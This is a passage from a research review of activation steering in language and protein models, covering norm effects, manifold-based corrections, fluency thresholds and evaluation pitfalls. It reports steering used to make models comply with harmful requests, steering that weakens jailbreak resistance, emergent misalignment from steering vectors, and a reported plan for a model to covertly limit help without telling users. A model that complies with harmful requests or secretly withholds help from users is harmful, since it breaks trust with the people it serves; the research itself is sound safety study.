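Aparin and Gaintseva also changed the direction of activations while holding their length and concept score fixed. They took activations from spherical steering and rotated the part perpendicular to s by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which raised perplexity by 22–23% on average. Rotating it towards directions in which activations vary a lot raised perplexity by 32–43%, compared with 15–21% for random directions, although each range comes from only two cases. An activation can therefore have a normal length and the intended concept score but still lose information that the model uses.

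### Why length matters after normalisation

These results are puzzling because normalisation removes any change in length before the activation reaches the next component. Extra length can therefore matter only in the residual stream, where later contributions change the direction of a longer activation less.

Let h' be the steered activation before scaling, and f₁, f₂ and so on the contributions that later layers add at that token. The final activation is

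β h' + f₁ + f₂ + …

The model normalises this sum before predicting the next word, so dividing the whole sum by β changes nothing:

h' + f₁/β + f₂/β + …

The same division works at every intermediate step, because each component's output depends only on the direction of the sum so far. Making the steered activations 20% longer therefore has the same effect as keeping their length and reducing every later contribution by a sixth, apart from the small constant that normalisation layers use to avoid dividing by zero.

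For example, a contribution of length 5 at right angles to an activation of length 10 turns the activation by 27 degrees, but by only 23 degrees if the activation is 20% longer.

This may explain why extra length helps only under strong steering. Later layers make useful contributions when the direction is close to normal, so reducing them does slight harm. When the direction is far from normal, those contributions may be poor enough that the model does better with less of them. The algebra shows that length acts through this balance, but the experiments don't test the inference that later contributions become harmful.

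Aparin and Gaintseva offer a different hypothesis, that an activation's length sets how much information it can carry. If a strongly steered activation has to keep its original length, the concept would take up much of that capacity and leave less for the context. A longer activation would have room for both.

Renormalisation shrinks the original and steering components by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ratio. In the example, both shrink from 10 to 7.07. The next sublayer normalises the activation, so it receives the same information with or without renormalisation. Extra length can protect the context only against what later layers add, and the algebra already describes that effect. The experiments don't provide evidence for a separate limit on capacity.

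Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Matched addition and spherical steering performed differently, but plain and renormalised addition performed about equally, even though their activations also point in the same direction and differ only in length. The balance with later layers should matter in both comparisons. It may have mattered more in one because the methods differ in how far they turn individual tokens, but Aparin and Gaintseva's results don't establish this.

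### Length as a test of naturalness

Checking an activation's length can catch some faults, because an activation with an extreme length is off-distribution. But a normal length is little evidence that an activation is on-distribution. Norm-preserving methods keep the length unchanged at any steering strength, even at a target score of 0.7, where perplexity rose 152-fold. Zhang and colleagues also rescaled every steered activation in their protein model to its original length, and the quality of the proteins still fell.

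A moderate deviation in norm is also weak evidence of harm. Under strong steering, activations with norms 20% too large gave lower perplexity than activations with the correct norm. In Gemma, a change of that size is well within the natural range. A limit on the norm would need to be set separately for each model, layer and token position, and it would still test only one number computed from a vector with several thousand components.

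The damage that remains when length is normal must come from changes in direction. Aparin and Gaintseva didn't measure how far the new directions were from natural ones, so we can't tell whether they did harm because they were unnatural. Testing that requires a measure that accounts for direction, such as the covariance of natural activations, which some steering methods use to limit where an activation can move.

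## Steering that follows the activation manifold or returns to it

If text still breaks down when activations have a normal length, the next thing to control is their direction, which requires a description of which activations are natural. Some researchers train a network to model activations in general, while others fit a curve to the activations for a single concept or record how much activations vary in each direction. They then use this description to steer with less disturbance. These methods could also test whether unnatural activations cause lost fluency, but only if researchers measure the activations as well as the text.

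### Correcting activations with a diffusion model

Luo and colleagues train a second network on a language model's activations. Their Generative Latent Prior (GLP) is a diffusion model, a type of network best known for turning random noise into images. To train it, they ran a Llama model on a billion tokens of web text and recorded each token's activation at the middle layer. They rescaled every entry to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. For each activation z₀, training draws random noise ε and a random number t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

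z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε

The network receives z_t and t and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. Moving backwards along the predicted direction û, in small steps from t to a lower value t', removes the noise:

z_t' = z_t + û (t' − t)

This procedure generates a new artificial activation when it starts from pure noise (t = 1). To correct an activation after adding the steering vector, Luo and colleagues rescale it as in training, mix it with an equal amount of noise (t = 0.5), remove the noise in 20 steps and undo the rescaling. The language model then continues from the corrected activation. With more noise, the GLP could change the activation more, but less of the steering would remain.

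A simple case shows what the correction does. Suppose natural activations follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s along some direction, and the GLP has learned this perfectly. At t = 0.5, a shift of size x from the mean then becomes, on average,

x s / √(s² + 1)

A shift of 4 shrinks to 2.83 if s is 1, but to 0.40 if s is 0.1. The correction therefore removes most of a shift in directions where natural activations barely vary and keeps most of it where they vary a lot. When s is 0.1, the corrected shift is still four standard deviations, down from 40. The correction also weakens the steering itself, which may be why Luo and colleagues use higher strengths with the GLP in examples matched for fluency, such as 3 instead of 2 for an "evil" persona.

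### How natural the GLP's activations are

Luo and colleagues compared artificial and natural activations using the Fréchet distance. They also tested sparse autoencoders, which had an easier task because they reconstructed real activations instead of starting from noise.

| Activations compared with a natural sample | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Another natural sample | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Largest GLP, starting from noise | 0.53 | 5.93 |
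| Sparse autoencoder | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The GLP was closer to the natural distribution in both models. Luo and colleagues call its samples "near-indistinguishable" from real activations, partly because the two sets overlap on a plot of the two directions of greatest variation. But the distances between GLP samples and real activations are more than twice those between natural samples, so some difference remains.

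They then tested the correction on ordinary text without steering. Replacing Llama 8B's activations with noised and denoised versions raised the model's loss by 0.0513, while replacing them with sparse autoencoder reconstructions raised it by 0.1976. These are perplexity increases of about 5% and 22%. In the chat version of the model, which the GLP was not trained on, the loss rose by 0.0860 and 0.2224 respectively.

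Luo and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder does worse because its reconstructions are further off-manifold, but the GLP may instead preserve more of the information needed to predict the text. Either way, the test shows that the correction does little damage to activations that needed no correcting, not that it makes steered activations natural.

### The balance of concept and fluency

Luo and colleagues tested steering at different strengths and compared the best concept rating available at each level of fluency. The concept rating is a judge model's assessment of the text, not the cosine between an activation and the steering direction. With 500 randomly chosen autoencoder directions in Llama 8B, the correction improved the trade-off between concept rating and fluency. It also helped with difference-in-means vectors for sentiment and with vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating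 personas. For sentiment, it helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation.

A better balance doesn't always mean good text. In the printed examples of the evil persona, the corrected and uncorrected versions both come from settings that scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency. For sentiment, the corrected and uncorrected text had the same average negative log-likelihood at the chosen strengths, 2.6 (a perplexity of about 13.5). But one uncorrected example repeats "I was a very good student" three times, while the corrected version begins a coherent story. Since loops lower perplexity, this score may understate how much the correction helped.

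The improvement may occur because the correction makes activations more natural, or because it removes the part of the steering vector that directly promotes certain words. The correction also adds fresh noise at every token, and the resulting variation in the push could interrupt a loop even if the activations were no more natural. Adding similar variation without using the learned distribution would test this last possibility.

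GLPs trained with more compute gave better steering results. Each 60-fold increase in compute halved the gap between the GLP's training loss and its estimated minimum, and steering improved as the loss fell. Fresh noise alone can't explain the improvement, because every GLP used the same amount. But a better GLP also reconstructs more of the original content from the noisy activation, which could improve the text by preserving more of its context.

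The GLP processes each token's activation separately, so it can't detect an activation that is natural in itself but wrong for its context. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest modelling several tokens together. They also suggest giving the GLP the unsteered activation, so that it wouldn't have to infer the details hidden by the noise.

### Testing the correction in a protein model

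In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) tested whether the correction makes steered activations more typical. They trained GLPs on activations from ESM-2, the family of protein models that Zhang and colleagues steered. They measured typicality by the GLP's prediction error, which should be low for activations like those in its training data. Steering raised the error, especially at high strengths, and one round of correction brought it back down.

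The correction also made steering more effective. For each of three properties (hydrophobicity, charge and instability), Hinjos and Urcelay tried to raise the value in some proteins and lower it in others. The two groups separated clearly at most steering strengths with the correction, but barely separated below the highest strength without it. The correction changed the properties even at a strength of zero, so they subtracted that effect when they reported each direction separately.

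But the correction did not improve the finished proteins. ESM-2 fills in masked positions in a sequence, and Hinjos and Urcelay steered a random 10% of positions at a time over 30 rounds. When they fed the finished sequences back through the model, its activations were no more typical for sequences made with the correction than for those made without it. A structure-prediction program also gave the sequences made with the correction no higher confidence scores for folding. Hinjos and Urcelay attribute this to the amount of rewriting rather than to the GLP.

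In this experiment, making individual activations more typical didn't improve the finished output. The result doesn't rule out a benefit under gentler rewriting, or in a language model that writes from left to right. The same GLP changed the activations and assessed their typicality, so the measure favours the correction. Measuring the distance from nearby natural activations would be a more independent check.

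### Following a curve through the days of the week

Wurgaft and colleagues instead use manifold steering, which follows a curve fitted to one concept, such as the loop of weekdays described earlier. To fit the loop, they reduce activations from layer 28 to 64 dimensions with PCA, then pass a cubic spline, a smooth curve made from joined cubic polynomials, through the average for each of the seven days.

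Each point on the loop has a coordinate u, like a distance marker on a road, and a function s(u) converts the coordinate back into an activation. To move from Monday to Thursday, ordinary steering mixes the two average activations, h₀ and h₁, while manifold steering mixes their coordinates:

straight path: (1 − t) h₀ + t h₁

curved path: s((1 − t) u₀ + t u₁)

If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius r, Monday and Thursday would be about 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight path would be 0.22 r from the centre, well away from the activations for any day. The midpoint of the curved path would be on the circle, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

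Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a path and averaged the resulting answer probabilities over 16 prompts. The probability moved steadily through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line, which they call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated words exceeded that of any single answer.

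Much of this would not show in the text. If the model's probability is split mainly between Monday and Thursday, it will still usually output one of them, and either is a well-formed answer. Only the probabilities show that the model has skipped Tuesday and Wednesday. A judge who sees a single fluent word can't tell whether it came from the usual distribution for a weekday question.

To measure this difference, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's unsteered answer probabilities. They compared two sets of probabilities, p and q, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

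d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

Suppose the model normally gives Tuesday a probability of 0.8 and Monday and Wednesday 0.1 each. If steering changes these to 0.1 for Tuesday and 0.45 each for Monday and Wednesday, the distance between the two distributions is about 0.35, compared with zero for identical distributions. The "energy" of a steering path is the average distance from its output probabilities to the nearest point on the natural output curve.

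The table gives the energies, along with the correlations between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve.

| Task | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, straight line | Energy, curved steering | Energy, straight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
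| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, straight steering had 2.8 times the energy of curved steering. This is stronger evidence than a fluency rating because it compares steered outputs directly with natural ones. But the comparison uses only questions with one correct answer, so an output can be unnatural for the weekday task without being unnatural for the model in general. For example, if a prompt said a meeting was on either Monday or Thursday, the unmodified model might also divide its probability between the two days.

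### Working backwards from natural outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a path of natural output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations mostly followed the curve fitted to natural activations. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of their variation, compared with 42% for a straight path. For ages, the figures were 47% and 24%.

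This makes it less likely that the agreement is an accident of how they drew the activation curve. However, the search could use only the 32 directions in which the task's activations varied most. The comparison also ignored any departure from the curve outside the few directions in which the curve itself extends, so an activation could match the curve well on this measure and still be unnatural in other directions.

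Similar results appear in other settings. When Wurgaft and colleagues gave the model a random walk on a 5-by-5 grid of words, manifold steering could change the row while leaving the column almost unchanged. In a small video model of a car on a hill, straight steering produced frames in which the car was blurred or in an ambiguous place. The effect of the straight path is visible here because an image, unlike a one-word answer, can show a mixture of two positions.

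*The Shape of Beliefs* found that steering in a straight line between number distributions produced predictions far from the intended distribution, while steering along a fitted curve kept them closer. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that curved steering helps most where the activation manifold is highly curved. One of its tests uses a linear classifier to check whether a steered activation shows the intended behaviour. Such a classifier can give a high score to an activation on the right side of its boundary even if that activation is far from any natural one.

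### Weighting changes by how activations vary

A steering vector for one concept can also move an activation along the directions of others. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to limit this with a method called COAST. If h is the original activation, x the steered one and f a direction for some other concept, they define the damage as the average squared change along all such directions:

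E[(fᵀ(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

COAST looks for the x with the least damage among activations that have the original length and a chosen concept score. The result of spherical steering already meets both conditions, so COAST starts there and reduces the damage step by step. If Σ is the same in all directions, that starting point already has the least damage, so the two methods give the same result.

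Nobody can list every concept direction in a model, so Nguyen and colleagues use the second-moment matrix of ordinary activations instead:

Σ = E[h hᵀ]

When the mean activation is zero, this is the covariance matrix. Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, so the two methods weight directions in opposite ways. The earlier example had two independent entries with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and here we assume that their means are zero.

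| Change to the activation | COAST's damage | Squared Mahalanobis length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 along the first axis | 25 × 100 = 2,500 | 25 / 100 = 0.25 |
| 5 along the second axis | 25 × 1 = 25 | 25 / 1 = 25 |

Of these two changes, COAST would make the second, while a method that minimised Mahalanobis distance would make the first. COAST therefore isn't designed to keep activations within their natural distribution. It may even increase their Mahalanobis distance, because it favours directions in which natural activations barely vary. *Genesis Steering* (2026), by contrast, assumes that activations at the same Mahalanobis distance from the mean are equally probable. In the example, [10, 0] and [0, 1] would be equally probable, but COAST scores the damage of moving from the mean to these points as 10,000 and 1 respectively.

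COAST's weighting may still make sense. Directions with high variation often carry information about the text, so moving along them can replace the right content with content that would be natural in another context. This fits the earlier work of Lee and Heimersheim and of Aparin and Gaintseva, who found such directions more sensitive than random ones. If COAST preserved text better than other methods, that would suggest that protecting content can matter more than staying near the centre of the distribution.

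Spherical steering and COAST differed little in their results. Nguyen and colleagues steered four models to comply with harmful requests and averaged the results over many steering strengths. Each cell of the table lists spherical steering first, then COAST. "Success" is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, and accuracy is an average over six standard benchmarks.

| Model | Success | Perplexity | Accuracy |
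|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67% → 52.13% | 6.60 → 6.53 | 65.95% → 65.70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68% → 54.76% | 5.67 → 5.56 | 60.10% → 60.43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64% → 6.93% | 2.81 → 2.80 | 71.41% → 71.39% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28% → 19.48% | 2.15 → 2.15 | 71.88% → 72.17% |

COAST's advantage over plain addition was much larger, with up to 20% higher accuracy at the same success rate. But spherical steering performed almost as well as COAST, so most of this advantage probably comes from features the two methods share rather than from the weighting. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that COAST sometimes fell behind because its optimisation steps were too large. It may also be that less damage, as measured by their formula, doesn't always mean better performance.

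Evidence for the formula comes from Qwen2.5-14B, where greater damage went with lower accuracy on all six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9. But each data point came from a different combination of method and strength, so steering strength could explain the correlation even if the choice of Σ added nothing.

### Training an intervention to stay close

Grant and colleagues want interventions to help explain how a model works, not just produce the expected answer. Distributed alignment search normally learns its coordinates by rewarding interventions that produce that answer, so it can succeed through a hidden pathway. Their counterfactual latent loss adds a penalty for interventions that leave activations far from natural ones.

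For each intervention, they find natural inputs that already have the properties the intervention is meant to create. They average those inputs' activations to get a target, h_CL, and compare it with the altered activation ĥ:

L = ½ |ĥ − h_CL|² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

Suppose two suitable natural activations are [4, 1] and [6, 1], so the target is [5, 1]. If the intervention produces [5, 3], the squared distance is 4 and the cosine is about 0.94, which gives a loss of 1.53, compared with −0.5 for a perfect match. A setting ε controls how much this loss counts relative to the reward for the right answer.

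In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, small values of ε reduced the Earth Mover's Distance between altered and natural activations without lowering the intervention's accuracy. Grant and colleagues then tested a modified version that applies the loss separately to each group of coordinates the search has linked to a variable, and that doesn't need the reward for the right answer. On artificial data with ten classes, the distance was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the usual training, and accuracy was above 99% with both.

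The usual training had therefore reached almost perfect accuracy with activations several times further from natural ones. Interventions trained with the new loss also transferred better to new classes, which is consistent with the earlier finding that greater divergence goes with poorer transfer (R² = 0.73).

The target is an average, so it can itself be unnatural. If the suitable natural activations form a ring, their average lies in the empty centre, and the loss pulls the intervention towards it. Even when the target is natural, a small divergence from it may activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues say that their loss reduces this risk but can't rule it out.

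### When fluency is both the test and the evidence

Luo and colleagues infer from the improved balance of concept and fluency that off-manifold activations contribute to failures in autoencoder steering. This assumes that the correction helped by making the activations more natural. Their experiments support the claim that the GLP improves steering, but the researchers don't report how far the steered activations were from natural ones before and after the correction. It would be circular to use the improved fluency as proof that the activations returned to the manifold, and then to use that return as proof that leaving the manifold had damaged fluency.

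The same objection applies to Eshraghi and colleagues, whose evidence for the safeguards is also that the text was more fluent. The other evaluations measured different things.

| Method | Evidence about the activations | Evidence about the output |
|---|---|---|
| GLP in language models | Distances for unsteered samples only | Ratings of concept and fluency, and perplexity |
| GLP in protein models | The GLP's own error | Target properties and predicted folding |
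| Manifold steering | Closeness to a fitted curve | Distance from natural output probabilities |
| COAST | Weighted size of the change | Compliance, benchmark accuracy and perplexity |
| Counterfactual latent loss | Earth Mover's Distance | Accuracy, including on new classes |

Grant and colleagues' evaluation is the least circular, because they measured activations and answers separately and used a different distance measure from the one they trained on. But they didn't test whether longer text remained fluent. The independent evidence for manifold steering is that its outputs resemble natural ones. Its activations lie on the fitted curve by construction, so their closeness to the curve isn't a finding.

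Herbster and colleagues used two simple measures, movement along the steering direction and cross-entropy. Under two other steering methods, activations stayed much closer to the target trait's usual range than under a fixed vector, and the gap grew only slightly as the strength increased. The first measure covers only one direction, so it can't show that the whole activation is natural.

A stronger test of the GLP would measure distance from natural activations with a metric not used to train it. At a fixed steering strength, researchers could check whether the answers that became more fluent were those whose activations moved closest to the natural range. They could compare this with a control that changes activations by the same amount without moving them towards that range. If both changes restored fluency equally well, the return to the natural range wouldn't explain the improvement.

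### Cost, data and scope

The GLP has the widest scope of these methods because it needs no labels and works with many steering vectors, but it takes a lot of computation to train and run. Training took up to 5.6 days on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and each GLP covers a single layer unless researchers train a multi-layer version. The GLP for Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters and runs about 20 times for each correction. Judging by parameter counts, correcting every token takes roughly eight times as much computation as running the language model itself.

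COAST needs only a sample of ordinary activations to estimate its matrix. It slowed generation by 0.9–4% compared with no steering, and by less than 1.5% compared with spherical steering. This makes it practical for long answers, but its gains are small and may not justify the extra computation.

Manifold steering needs little computation once the curve is fitted, but it is hard to know what the curve should connect. Days and ages have an obvious order, while there is no agreed sequence of points from honest to sycophantic, or from refusal to compliance. Wurgaft and colleagues have also tested only the next word in their language experiments, so the method's effect on a full paragraph is unknown. The counterfactual latent loss similarly needs labels, since researchers must already know which natural inputs share the properties they want to create.

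Another option is to build a restriction into the model from the start. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, each feed-forward network reads a reconstruction made from a small set of active features. Any part of a steering vector that the reconstruction leaves out can't affect that network. These models were easier to steer than ordinary ones paired with sparse autoencoders, but at 1.3 billion parameters they took an estimated 8 to 14 times as much compute to train to a similar level of ability.

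## Using fluency checks when controlling behaviour

Most people who steer a model apply a vector and choose its strength by checking whether the text still reads well, rather than fitting a curve to the model's activations or training a network to correct them. That makes sense if the aim is usable text. But fluency scores also affect which answers count as results, which matters when researchers use steering to test whether a model is safe.

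### Choosing a steering strength

Stronger steering doesn't always produce more of the target behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* tried strengths from 1 to 20 and found that trait ratings typically peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first ruling out strengths at which the model clearly degenerates, for example by giving nearly all its probability to a few tokens. From the remaining strengths, they suggest choosing the one that produces the most of the target concept while keeping the rise in cross-entropy below a set limit.

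Many studies use a simple fluency cut-off. Herbster and colleagues choose the setting with the highest trait rating among those that keep at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered, well-prompted model. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers prose between calm and storm, tried 224 settings and kept those with an average coherence above 2.5. Dang and Ngo flag any perplexity above 2.0 and also check for repetition, compressibility and characters from the wrong script.

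The choice of cut-off is partly arbitrary. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) steers models to ask particular kinds of question and rates fluency and format together from 0 to 5. Morise uses a threshold of 4.0 for the curves, 4.5 for the table of Llama results and 4.9 for Gemma. An average can also hide a few complete failures. If 90 answers score 100 for coherence and ten score 0, the average is 90.

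*Steer Like the LLM* compares steering methods at equal coherence instead of equal strength. It finds the strength for each method by binary search between 0 and 10, raising the strength when the text is more coherent than the target and lowering it otherwise. This makes the comparison fair, but the search can miss the right strength if coherence doesn't fall steadily as strength increases.

Izawa and colleagues compare methods using whole curves of effect against coherence. For each coherence level, they take the highest trait rating a method reaches at that level or above. They then average these ratings over coherence levels from 80 to the highest that every method reaches.

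The ranking can depend on the lowest coherence threshold included in the average. Suppose method A has three settings, with trait ratings of 30, 60 and 80 at coherences of 90, 85 and 70, while method B has one setting, with a trait rating of 50 at a coherence of 90. If we take each method's highest trait rating at or above each threshold, averaging over thresholds from 80 to 90 gives 45 for A and 50 for B, so B ranks higher. Averaging from 65 to 90 gives 58 for A and still 50 for B, so A ranks higher.

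### When broken answers count as results

Suppose researchers test whether steering makes a model comply with harmful requests, and they count every answer without a refusal phrase as compliance. They would then wrongly count a page of the word "like" repeated over and over as compliance. A classifier that detects harmful content would wrongly label the same page as safe.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) uses both kinds of measure to study vectors meant to reduce needless refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, one trained vector raised perplexity from about 3.8 to 16 and cut the MMLU score from 0.62 to 0.33. It also had the smallest loss of safety under jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), at 0.05 compared with 0.12–0.18 for the other methods. Broken answers could explain this, because they contain little harmful content for the classifier to detect.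 But the vector also barely reduced needless refusals, so it may have affected refusal less than the other methods did.

In a test with two possible answers, a broken model tends to choose at random. If it originally gave the sycophantic answer 80% of the time, breaking it would lower the rate to about 50% and look like a large improvement. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) therefore flags a setting as degraded when the rate is near 50% and the model's scores resemble those under random vectors. The paper does not use this flag to choose the strength, but its selection rule favours settings whose scores are far from those under random vectors, which probably excludes many broken ones.

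Removing broken answers can also make steering seem to change a model's decisions when it hasn't. For example, suppose ten of 100 answers are harmful, and steering changes no decisions but garbles half of the 90 harmless answers. Filtering leaves 55 answers, ten of them harmful, so the harmful rate seems to have risen from 10% to 18%. Researchers can avoid this error by reporting harmful, harmless and broken answers as shares of all 100, or by comparing the 55 answers with the unsteered answers to the same prompts, of which 18% were also harmful.

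### Steering three attention heads

Some methods improve coherence without limiting an activation's length or its distance from natural ones. Izawa and colleagues suspected that a vector taken from the residual stream carries a lot of content unrelated to the target persona. Each attention layer has parallel units called heads, which each add to the stream. The researchers scored each head by the dot product of its contribution to the persona vector with the persona vector of the whole attention layer. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas. Qwen's three heads are in its layer 20, and Llama's are in its layer 14.

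Steering only these heads gave the best balance of trait expression and coherence in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. When used to make Qwen humorous, it gave an average trait rating of 60.7 at coherences of 80 and above, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream at the end of the layer. The three exceptions on Llama were strengthening the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas.

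In these models, a head's output passes through a fixed matrix before joining the residual stream, so adding a constant vector to the outputs of three heads has the same effect as adding a different constant vector to the stream just after attention. Head steering is therefore ordinary steering of the residual stream, with a vector that leaves out the contributions of the other heads and earlier layers.

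The better results show that the choice of vector matters. The new vector might produce the same humour while displacing activations less, which would fit the off-manifold explanation. It might also lack a component that directly promotes words such as "like". Izawa and colleagues didn't measure how far the steered activations were from natural ones, so their results don't distinguish these explanations.

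### Training for effect and quality together

Xu and colleagues propose SPLIT, a loss function for training steering vectors, adapters or weight updates. It uses the same pairs of answers as their preference score. If L_p is the model's loss on the answer that expresses the concept and L_n its loss on the opposite answer, the quantity to minimise is

L = λ_p L_p + λ_n L_n + γ max(0, θ − (L_n − L_p))

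The first two terms keep both answers plausible. The last is a penalty that applies until the first answer's loss is lower than the second's by a margin θ. The weights of the three terms are λ_p, λ_n and γ. If all three weights are 1, θ is 2, and the losses are 2 and 3, the total is 5 plus a penalty of 1, or 6. Raising L_n to 6 would remove the penalty but increase the total to 8. Changing the losses to 1.5 and 3.5 would also remove the penalty but reduce the total to 5, so training favours the second change.

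Xu and colleagues tested SPLIT on concepts from AxBench, with a judge rating concept, instruction-following and fluency from 0 to 2. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which penalises a single low rating more than an ordinary average does. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the result zero.

For steering vectors in Gemma-2-9B, SPLIT scored 1.85 for concept and 1.65 on the combined measure, while RePS, an earlier training objective, scored 1.70 and 1.56. With weight updates, SPLIT again had the higher concept score (1.85 against 1.78) but a slightly lower combined score (1.62 against 1.64), which a comparison of concept scores alone would have missed.

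Xu and colleagues derived SPLIT from their off-manifold account, but its loss rewards good predictions and does not measure distance from the manifold. Training for good predictions should reduce the damage whatever its cause, so SPLIT's success is little evidence that the trained interventions work by keeping activations on the manifold.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

Herbster and colleagues decide token by token whether to steer. They train a classifier to separate two kinds of activations, such as honest and dishonest ones, and use its boundary as a threshold along the steering direction. One of their methods moves every token below the threshold to a chosen target. The other reflects those tokens across the threshold, so a token just below it moves only slightly. Neither method changes tokens above the threshold. In the example below, the threshold is 2.

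| Starting position | Fixed vector of length 5 | Move to a target of 4 | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 6.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

All three methods made Llama-3.3-70B much more honest or compassionate after a system prompt told it to be the opposite. At the settings that worked best, the fixed vector lowered scores on MMLU and two tests of written answers. Reflection preserved these scores best. Moving tokens to a target also preserved them well, except when steering Llama towards honesty. In that case, activations for neutral prompts fell near or below the threshold, so the method steered text unrelated to honesty.

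Selective steering avoids pushing activations far beyond the normal range for the trait, which should help preserve fluency if the off-manifold explanation is right. But it also changes activations at fewer tokens and shifts many of them less, which should reduce damage from any cause. A useful control would apply the same set of shifts to randomly chosen tokens.

### Long conversations

Steering settings that work for one answer may fail later in a conversation. The model caches the key and value vectors that attention uses to read earlier tokens, which avoids reprocessing the conversation for every new token. Layers after the steered one compute these vectors from altered activations, and the altered vectors stay in the cache even if steering stops.

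*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) kept this cache through 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. It compared its own method, CCS, with CAA, which adds a difference-in-means vector, and with Linear-AcT, another steering method. It chose each method's settings on the first turn and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on the target concept.

| Method | First turn | Last turn |
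|---|---|---|
| CCS | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-AcT | 52% | 37% |
| CAA | 36% | 10% |

With CAA, replies fell into repetitive loops. With the system prompt, replies stayed fluent but drifted away from the concept. The decline for CCS was in fluency, since the share of its replies on the concept rose from 95% to 98%. The share that were on the concept but not fluent rose from 2% at the start to about 18% by the last turn.

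These results don't separate the effect of the altered cache from that of the text already in the conversation. Researchers could test this by clearing the cache, having the unsteered model read the same transcript, and then resuming steering. If the loops continued, the text would be enough to explain them.

Rating each reply separately can also miss a problem that spans several replies. In Herbster and colleagues' five-turn honesty conversations, all three methods kept coherence close to that of an honest, unsteered model. But the fixed vector made the model reuse more sentences and four-word sequences from earlier turns, while reflection kept this reuse close to the unsteered level. The comparison with an unsteered conversation matters because repetition between turns rises naturally as the history grows.

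### Failures behind fluent text

Goyal and Daumé found a more serious failure that fluency checks missed. They tested five steering methods on four models, aiming to stop the models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife. The training examples also showed the model refusing harmful requests. They then combined each of 100 harmful requests with each of 25 jailbreak prompts, which gave 2,500 tests.

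The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Safety is one minus the harm score from a classifier. Partial orthogonalisation removes the part of the vector that overlaps with the direction for refusing harmful requests.

| Method | Perplexity | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.84 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference in means | 3.88 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
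| Classifier direction | 4.24 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | 4.01 | 0.94 | 0.30 |

With the difference-in-means vector, perplexity barely changed and the model still refused most plain harmful requests, yet its safety score under jailbreaks halved. Steering weakened resistance to jailbreaks in all four models. Similarly, when Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely more on information in the prompt, irrelevant information misled the models more often.

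They suggest that a vector encouraging compliance can complete a shift started by jailbreak prompts, which in Qwen moved the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. The resulting activations need not be unnatural, so a check on distance could miss the failure too. This failure differs from a dormant change through a hidden pathway, although testing more varied prompts helps to find both.

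*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) argues that developers can isolate the part of a steering vector that weakens safety and reduce its effect. Fluent output can make a safety failure worse. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models given vectors taken from their counterparts fine-tuned on insecure code gave fluent harmful answers to some requests that the fine-tuned models refused.

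### Three claims that need different evidence

A good result from steering can support three different claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The method controls the model's output | Behaviour and quality on all test prompts, including broken answers, long conversations and attacks |
| The direction is part of the model's natural mechanism | The direction tracks the behaviour without steering, and removing it weakens the behaviour |
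| A steered safety test predicts unsteered behaviour | Agreement with known unsteered behaviour, and no similar effect from unrelated vectors |

The first claim doesn't require natural activations, and fluency is part of success. But a user may not be able to tell that anyone has altered the model. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would limit its help with developing frontier AI without telling the user, with steering vectors among the possible methods. Zvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company withdrew the plan within 48 hours after strong criticism.

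For the second claim, Izawa and colleagues also have evidence from an experiment without steering. They prompted Qwen to adopt a persona and set the outputs of its high-scoring heads to zero. The trait rating dropped sharply while coherence and MMLU scores stayed level, so the model seems to use these heads even without steering. Setting outputs to zero is also an artificial change, but general damage is an unlikely explanation because zeroing random heads did not cause the same drop.

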